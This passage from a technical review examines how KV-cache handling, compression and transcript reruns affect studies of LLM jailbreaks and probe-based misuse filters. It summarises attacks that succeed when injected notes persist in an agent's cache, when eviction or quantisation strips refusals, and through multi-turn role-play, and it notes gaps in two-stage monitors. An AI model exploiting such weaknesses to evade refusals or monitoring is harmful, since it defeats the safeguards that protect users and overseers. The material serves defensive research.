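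In Zhang and Yang's main scenario, an agent has to send a confidential document to an approved recipient, and a rejected step contains a note that names someone else. The note could appear as a retrieved document, a tool's output or a user message, and its wording ranged from a neutral statement to a command. They tested nine versions on each of seven models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, for 63 combinations in total.

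Either the cache or some trace of the rejected text in the new request could cause a wrong delivery. Zhang and Yang distinguished between these causes with a same-tokens, different-cache test. They gave the model an identical final message in two runs and checked that the message never mentioned the wrong recipient. In one run the cache still contained the rejected step, and in the other they had rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript. They also processed the complete text from the start, once with the rejected step and once without it.

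| What the model had processed before the final message | Where the rejected step was | Wrong deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Old cache | In the cache only | 25 of 63 |
| Rebuilt cache | Nowhere | 0 of 63 |
| Full text with the rejected step, processed afresh | In the text | 25 of 63 |
| Full text without the rejected step, processed afresh | Nowhere | 0 of 63 |

In all 63 versions, the old cache had the same effect as leaving the rejected step in the text. The rejected step also made the cache longer, which moved the final message to a later position. To check whether this shift caused the wrong deliveries, Zhang and Yang replaced only the tokens naming the wrong recipient with the same number of neutral tokens. The cache length stayed the same, but wrong deliveries fell from 25 to zero, so they were caused by the content of the deleted text and not its length.

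Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B sent the document to the wrong recipient in all nine versions, while three models never did. The deleted step was still in the cache of those three models too, so a model may behave correctly even when its state differed from the one a rerun would show. Since all 63 versions come from one scenario, 25 out of 63 is not an estimate of how often agents make this mistake in practice.

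The problem can occur even when a framework restores the transcript correctly. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models with LangGraph, an agent-building tool that can return a conversation to an earlier point. LangGraph restored the transcript every time but had no control over the separately stored cache, and 25 of 45 deliveries still went to the wrong recipient. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the last accepted message, and restoring an earlier copy each solved the problem. Some serving programs, including vLLM, avoid it because they reuse cached entries only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens.

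Zhang and Yang did not read activations, but a probe applied to a full pass over their cleaned transcript would measure the state with the rebuilt cache. With that cache, the model sent nothing to the wrong person. An investigator who used the probe's reading to explain one of the 25 wrong deliveries would be examining a state that didn't cause it.

Datasets of attacks can have the same problem if, like the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, they leave out routes that the attacker abandoned. Researchers who build such a dataset need to roll back the model's cache along with the text. Otherwise, the states recorded during the attack will still reflect refusals that no longer appear in the transcript.

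#### Which layers carry the topic

If only some layers of a cache are wrong, the model's behaviour may not reveal it. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) took four Qwen 3 models that were writing about espresso and replaced part of each model's cache with entries from a text about the life cycle of stars. The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, and in all 64 the replacement covered every layer.

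The topic never changed in the other configurations, which replaced only the earliest or latest quarter of the layers. The range of settings implies that 108 configurations replaced all layers, so the topic changed in about 59% of those. The results don't support the idea that replacing later layers alone can redirect the text, although the paper's introduction suggests that replacing later layers can do so.

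Information about the topic therefore seems to be spread widely enough for the untouched layers to preserve it. Ganesh and colleagues didn't test any number of layers between a quarter and all of them, so the number needed is unknown. They also tested only one pair of topics, in single-turn conversations.

Replacing some layers could still have smaller effects. In one Qwen 3 14B run, replacing the last quarter of the layers made the model repeat numbers in a list, while replacing the first quarter did not. Similar output is weak evidence of a similar state, because a rerun could produce text on the right topic and still have the wrong values at the layer a probe reads.

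### When the live cache has lost something

The cache of a long conversation can take up a lot of memory, so providers often compress it. Eviction deletes the entries for some tokens, usually those that have received little attention. Quantisation keeps all the entries but stores each number with fewer bits. In either case, a rerun with an uncompressed cache gives the model information it lacked, or had only approximately, in the live conversation.

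#### Deleted entries and refusals

Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, measured how eviction affects jailbreaks. They used Llama-3.1-8B with FastKV, a method that passes only some tokens to the later layers (25% here). With attack prompts written by the same model, the success rate rose from 44.0% with the full cache to 50.6% with the compressed cache. With prompts written by a different model, it rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. Both figures are averages over ten random seeds.

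Ni and Lao suggest that compression can delete the tokens that would have made the model recognise a harmful request. However, they counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I apologize", so compression might have changed the wording of the model's refusals without making it refuse less often.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* that counting refusals with a phrase list can produce a false drop when the model refuses in words that aren't on the list. They put about 2,000 tokens of neutral text before each of 200 harmful requests, then kept only the first four entries of the cache and the last 30%. Measured with a phrase list, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate appeared to fall from 98.0% to 80.5%. A trained classifier that scored the same replies found almost no change, from 99.0% to 99.5%. People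 who examined 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed sided with the classifier 53 times.

The gap was even larger in Llama-3.2-3B, where the phrase list showed a fall from 96% to 39% and the classifier found refusals in every case. It disappeared without neutral text, and also with SnapKV, which uses attention to choose which entries to keep. Chen and colleagues did not test FastKV or the attacks used for AnchorKV, so some of the increase Ni and Lao measured may be real. On another set of harmful requests, the classifier also found a small drop in Qwen's refusals, from 97.0% to 92.5%. Rescoring the AnchorKV replies with a classifier would show how much of the effect remains.

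Another AnchorKV result doesn't depend on the phrase list. Ni and Lao looked for a harm direction in the cached keys instead of the residual stream. They averaged the keys over each prompt's tokens at layer 15 and, like Husieva and Alvarez, took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. On 208 new prompts, this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996. The harmless prompts were rewrites of the harmful ones, with similar structure but a benign purpose, so sentence structure alone can't explain the result, though vocabulary might. The result suggests that researchers could read harmfulness from a saved cache, at least for single prompts.

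AnchorKV uses this direction to make tokens that point towards harm more likely to be dropped. At moderate strengths, the measured attack success rate fell from 68% to between 13% and 17%, but at the highest strength it rose to 78%. Two compressed caches of the same size can therefore lead to very different measured behaviour, so reporting that a system kept 25% of its tokens doesn't fully describe its state.

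#### Fewer bits for each number

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how many requests a model refused with a 16-bit cache but answered with a more compressed one. They identified refusals with a classifier, which they checked against human judgements, rather than with a list of phrases.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by just 3%, so a provider who checked only perplexity would have missed the problem. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals with 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them with 2. No single number of bits was safe for all 11 models.

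Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals with 4 bits, but that result is harder to interpret because the model was probably producing very poor text. Its perplexity was already about 1,800 times higher than normal with 6 bits. The answers that weren't refusals may therefore not have been useful to an attacker.

Xu and colleagues also tested a few multi-turn scenarios, in which the user gradually builds trust, changes the context or sets up a role-play. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral lost none. Mistral did lose some refusals on single requests, so the effect of compression on a multi-turn attack can't be inferred from its effect on single requests.

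Standard serving software can cause the same problem. In vLLM, storing the cache in one 8-bit format removed 30.3% of Qwen's refusals, and storing it in another removed 7.1%. If someone collected jailbreaks from that system and reran the transcripts with a 16-bit cache, they could record the states of a model that would have refused.

### What a study should record

A study that reports internal states needs to give enough detail for readers to tell which of these differences could affect its results.

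| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact token IDs and their positions | The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "unsafe" as two tokens, while a rerun from the text reads it as one. |
| The chat template and everything it removes | It adds the markers between messages and may delete earlier reasoning. |
| The number format for the weights, the calculations and the cache | Each can differ from the others, and each affects rounding. |
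| The cache settings | These include the compression method, the share of tokens kept, the number of bits, and what happens to the cache after a deleted or repeated step. |
| How the software built each state | It may have kept the live cache, processed the tokens one at a time or prefilled them together. Batch size, hardware and software versions also belong here. |

Lorup's study is a good example to follow. It lists the graphics processor, the attention routine, the batch size, the rule for choosing tokens, and the version of every major program. It also gives hashes of the model files, so other researchers with access to the files can confirm they have the same version.

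Researchers can also measure the mismatch in their own setup. They could save the live states for a small sample of conversations, rerun each transcript twice, and calculate the probe score for the live state and both reruns. The difference between the two reruns' scores shows the noise, and the difference between the live score and the rerun scores shows the reconstruction error. If that error is small compared with the difference in scores between attacks and harmless conversations, rerunning the remaining transcripts is reasonable.

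This check requires access to the live states, which researchers don't have if they collect conversations through a hosted service and rerun them on their own copy of the same open model. The service may not disclose its precision or cache settings either. These researchers can still report how their copy represents the text, but they can't assume the hosted model was in the same state when it replied.

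## What does each method cost?

Saving a model's live states avoids the problems of rerunning transcripts, but a full set of states can take up tens of thousands of times as much space as the text. For example, a conversation with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 might have ten turns of 800 tokens each. This model has 32 layers, and each of its residual-stream vectors contains 4,096 16-bit (two-byte) numbers.

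### Storing the states

Every layer has eight key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. One token therefore adds

2 × 8 × 128 × 32 = 65,536 numbers

to the cache, or 131,072 bytes. For all 8,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 1.05 GB.

In each layer, a token has 2,048 numbers in the cache and 4,096 in the residual stream. Saving the residual stream at every layer therefore takes twice as much space as saving the cache. Saving only the last token's vector at one layer takes 8,192 bytes per turn, or about 82 kB for the conversation.

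| What the researcher saves | One conversation | 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs, at four bytes each | 32 kB | 32 MB |
| One vector per turn, at one layer | 82 kB | 82 MB |
| One vector per turn, at every layer | 2.6 MB | 2.6 GB |
| Every token's vector, at one layer | 66 MB | 66 GB |
| The key-value cache | 1.05 GB | 1.05 TB |
| Every token's vector, at every layer | 2.1 GB | 2.1 TB |

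Kulkarni saves one vector per user message and reports that 1,000 conversations take up about 48 MB in compressed files. This is plausible, because six vectors of 5,120 numbers take up 61 kB at 16 bits per number, or 61 MB for 1,000 conversations, before compression. Kulkarni converts the numbers to 32 bits, but this only adds zeros, which take up almost no space once compressed.

### Processing the conversation

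A full-transcript pass and a live conversation in which the software keeps the cache both process each of the 8,000 tokens once. If the model is already serving a user, recording a trace adds only the work of copying the vectors.

The cost rises if the software discards the cache and processes the whole history again after each turn. The total is then

800 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 800 × 55 = 44,000 tokens,

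or 5.5 times as many. For a conversation of N equal turns the factor is (N + 1)/2, so with 50 turns it would be 25.5.

Kulkarni's published procedure runs the model on the whole conversation so far at every user message. The total is slightly lower than in this calculation, because each pass stops before the model's next reply. A single pass over the finished transcript would avoid the repeated work.

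A cache saves much more computation when the researcher also asks test questions. Suppose a researcher asks 50 questions after every turn and reads the model's state at two possible answers to each, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their yes/no questions. Without a cache, the model processes the history 100 times per turn, or 100 × 44,000 = 4.4 million history tokens over 10 turns. With a cache, it processes the 8,000 conversation tokens once and then only the questions and answers. If each question and answer together take 25 tokens, they add 100 × 10 × 25 = 25,000 tokens, for a total of 33,000.

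Each test must start from the same point in the conversation, or the model could attend to earlier test questions when processing later ones. The tests can share one cached copy of the conversation history. Each 25-token test then adds only 3.3 MB of new entries, so 100 tests need about 330 MB of extra memory, compared with 105 GB for 100 full copies of the cache after the tenth turn.

| Method | Tokens processed |
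|---|---|
| Final turn alone | 800 |
| Each of the ten turns alone | 8,000 |
| Full-transcript pass, or live conversation with a cache | 8,000 |
| Growing history processed afresh at each turn | 44,000 |
| Test questions after each turn, with a cache | 33,000 |
| Test questions after each turn, without a cache | 4,425,000 |

Isolated readings use few tokens only if the researcher reads a few turns, or only the user's messages. Reading all ten turns separately takes as many tokens as the full-transcript pass but loses the context.

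#### What token counts leave out

Token counts weight every token equally, but later tokens take more compute because they have more earlier tokens to attend to. To estimate the difference, we can start with a common approximation of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Anthropic's Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on filters against jailbreaks. For the Llama model, this approximation gives 16 billion operations per token, excluding the part of attention that grows with context.

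For a token with n tokens in its context, attention takes roughly 4 × 4,096 × n operations in each layer, half to compare the query with the keys and half to add up the values. Over 32 layers, this comes to about 4.2 billion operations for the last token of the conversation, about a quarter as many as the rest of the model takes. At 80,000 tokens, attention would take more than twice as many operations as the rest of the model.

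The full-transcript pass then takes about 145 trillion operations, and repeatedly processing the growing history takes about 770 trillion. The ratio is 5.3, slightly below the 5.5 ratio of token counts, because the repeated passes mostly cover shorter histories, where attention takes fewer operations per token. Token count is therefore a good guide to the computation needed for a conversation of this length.

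Operation counts don't directly determine running time. Rerunning a finished transcript is usually much faster than having the model write the replies again, because prefill processes many tokens in parallel.

### Running a probe beside the model

A linear probe needs very little computation once the model has computed an activation. For Qwen 2.5 32B, whose vectors have 5,120 numbers, the multi-turn version of *NeuroFilter* takes 10,240 operations per turn, one multiplication and one addition for each number. It needs 40 KiB of memory for the probe's weights and the previous activation, and adds 0.063 milliseconds.

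The software could use even less memory by storing a single number, the starting state's projection onto the probe's direction, instead of the previous activation. This would be enough because the score measures only net movement along that direction.

NeuroFilter's developers compared how much time different filters add when they let a message through. An unguarded agent took 6.031 seconds on average, and adding NeuroFilter did not measurably change that. Llama Guard 4, which runs a separate language model, raised the average to 6.412 seconds. A system of firewalls built from language models added 2.82 seconds per query.

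With a 32-billion-parameter agent, NeuroFilter took 632 milliseconds to block a prompt, compared with 549 for Llama Guard. NeuroFilter was slower because the agent has to process the prompt before the probe can read its state, while Llama Guard can reject the prompt without running the agent. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, NeuroFilter took 90 milliseconds and Llama Guard took 497. Even with the larger agent, Llama Guard would be faster overall only if more than about 82% of prompts were blocked, assuming both filters block the same ones.

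The reported training figure is less informative because it counts the 4.47 billion operations used to fit the multi-turn probe but excludes those used to produce the activations. By the same approximation as before, running a single token through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 billion operations, so nearly all the computation in training the probe comes from running the model on the training conversations.

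Kulkarni separates the two steps for this reason. A graphics processor runs the model once and saves the activations, and an ordinary processor can then train new versions of the classifier. The reported times for this second step are under a second for retraining, under 30 seconds for more than 20,000 turns, and under two minutes for training and evaluation. A variant that first trains a small neural network on the activations takes about ten minutes longer.

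For live use, Kulkarni estimates an overhead of about 100 milliseconds per turn, more than 1,000 times NeuroFilter's figure. The paper doesn't break down its estimate, so the two figures may cover different work. Kulkarni also ran the models with a basic attention routine, which the paper describes as necessary for copying the activations. Such routines are usually slower on long texts than optimised ones, so if a provider had to switch to one, the change could add far more time than the classifier takes.

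### What Anthropic and Google report

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe is part of a system meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads every layer at every token, in the prompt and as the model writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

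They estimate that such a probe reading all layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Their estimate uses a vector width of 4,096, while Kulkarni lists 5,376 for the same model. The larger width would increase the probe's operations by about a third, but the probe would still need thousands of times fewer than the classifier. In the Llama example, an all-layer probe would take about 262,000 operations per token.

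The second classifier, which ran on about 5.5% of traffic, accounted for most of the remaining compute. The team's previous two-stage system used a small language model instead of a probe for the first check. That model used about 33% as much compute per exchange as the Haiku classifier and sent about 10% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier.

| First check | Cost of first check | Cost of second check | Total |
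|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe | Almost 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The new total is about an eighth of the old one, which matches the reduction the paper reports. The new system used about one-fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on every exchange. Part of that reduction came from a newer classifier and more efficient software rather than from the probe.

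The paper also reports that the new system's overhead is 3.5% of the cost of Anthropic's previous generation of filters, not of the cost of running Claude. The original version of those filters reportedly added 23% to computing costs. If the version used for comparison added the same amount, the new system would add about 0.8%, but this is a rough estimate because the two versions differ.

Kramár and colleagues at Google report similar figures. Their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language model monitors with comparable accuracy. Using a probe and sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap considerably.

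Including long prompts in the training data made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory and the software had to keep moving them in and out. Even at one layer of the Llama model, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would produce 7.4 GB of activations.

Kramár and colleagues at Google recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads only one layer, so that researchers can try many probe designs without running the model again. They contrast this with Anthropic's approach for multi-layer probes, which is to regenerate the activations during training. The difference makes sense given the storage required. For 10,000 conversations like the one in the example, storing every token's vector would take about 655 GB for one layer and 21 TB for all 32.

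Once the activations are on disk, training a probe many times takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This lowered their weighted error by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical starting point. Switching from the simplest linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039, so a team with a limited budget would do better to compare designs than to retrain one design many times.

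### Access to the model

All these methods except reading text require access to the model's internal states. Kulkarni's detector needs a model that the operator runs itself, because an ordinary hosted service returns text but not activations. Anthropic and Google can put probes in their own models, but an outside researcher can't normally access those models' activations. The researcher can run transcripts from those models through an open model, but this measures how the open model represents the conversation.

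Open models still need suitable hardware. Kulkarni used one graphics processor with 141 GB of memory for the models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, and two with 80 GB each for Llama 3.1 70B. The NeuroFilter experiments ran on a single 80 GB processor, with the weights of all three main models compressed to about four bits each.

### Fresh attacks for each model

An attack that works on one model may fail on another, and every reply affects what the attacker writes next, so a study of successful attacks needs new conversations for each model. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed 20 attacks on each of ten objectives and up to ten turns per attack, which requires up to 2,000 replies from each model, not counting retries. The attacker and the judge are usually language models too, so running them takes additional compute.

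Kulkarni avoided most of this expense by having Qwen3-235B write both sides of 1,922 conversations and feeding the same text to all four models. Generating the conversations required two large GPUs, but it only had to be done once. The drawback is that the conversations are off-policy for all four models.

Testing a filter against people trying to defeat it costs still more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that human testers spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system. The testers found one serious weakness. A small academic team could train a similar probe, but it would struggle to pay for that much testing.

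### Labelling turns

Labelling every turn of 1,000 ten-turn conversations takes 10,000 labels, compared with 1,000 for labelling each conversation once. Kulkarni had the model that wrote the synthetic conversations label each turn as it wrote, which costs almost nothing. To check the labels, three other language models labelled 531 turns from 50 of the conversations without seeing the original labels.

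Agreement between the original labels and each judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66 to 0.69. Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The judges agreed somewhat more with each other, at 0.75 to 0.78. They did worst on turns labelled "pivoting", recognising between 65% and 86% of them. An early-warning system depends on these labels, so they're the ones most worth paying people to check.

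Google had cybersecurity specialists select and label its short attack prompts, along with harmless requests that resemble attacks, because the two were difficult to tell apart.

A probe may not need a very large labelled training set. On the mosaic attacks, reducing NeuroFilter's training set from 250 conversations to 150 lowered accuracy by at most 2% at all but two turns. With 100 conversations, the loss was at most 6%. But the test conversations came from the same benchmark as the training conversations, so a provider might need more examples to cover the variety of real traffic.

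### Retraining for each model

When a provider changes its model, activations from the old model no longer match those from the new one. Kulkarni says every probe then needs retraining, and NeuroFilter's developers recommend retraining after fine-tuning. Retraining on 1,000 stored conversations like the example would mean running 8 million tokens through the new model and then fitting a classifier, which is quick.

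The provider can reuse the labels if it feeds the new model exactly the same text. If the new model writes its own replies, the provider has to redo any labels that depend on them.

Kulkarni suggests that a new deployment needs about 1,000 synthetic conversations and at least 20 labelled real ones. The minimum of 20 looks too low. In the paper's experiments on mixing data, false positives fell below 1% when real conversations made up a quarter of the training set, which would mean adding about 333 real conversations to 1,000 synthetic ones.

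### Which savings lose information

Keeping the cache instead of processing the history again, or replacing repeated passes with one full-transcript pass, gives the same states apart from small rounding differences. Saving only the token IDs is enough to recompute the states if the researcher still has the same model and records its settings. In the example, this reduces storage from 2.1 GB to 32 kB, but the model has to process the 8,000 tokens again.

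Other ways of saving storage lose information permanently unless the researcher also keeps the tokens. Someone who saves one vector per turn can't later look at another layer or find out what happened in the middle of a reply. Averaging over a reply loses the order of its tokens. Someone who saves only drift and path length can't later train a new probe for a particular direction.

Reading fewer layers can also discard useful information. In Anthropic's tests, probes that read fewer layers consistently missed more attacks than the one that read all of them. Shortening the conversation is even riskier when the attack is gradual. Kulkarni limits inputs to 4,096 tokens, which would cut off almost half of the example conversation.

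A two-stage filter loses information in a different way, because the second classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags. The probe's threshold therefore determines both how much compute the filter uses and how many attacks get no second check. The provider can estimate how many attacks the probe misses by saving a random sample of unflagged exchanges and running the second classifier on them later.
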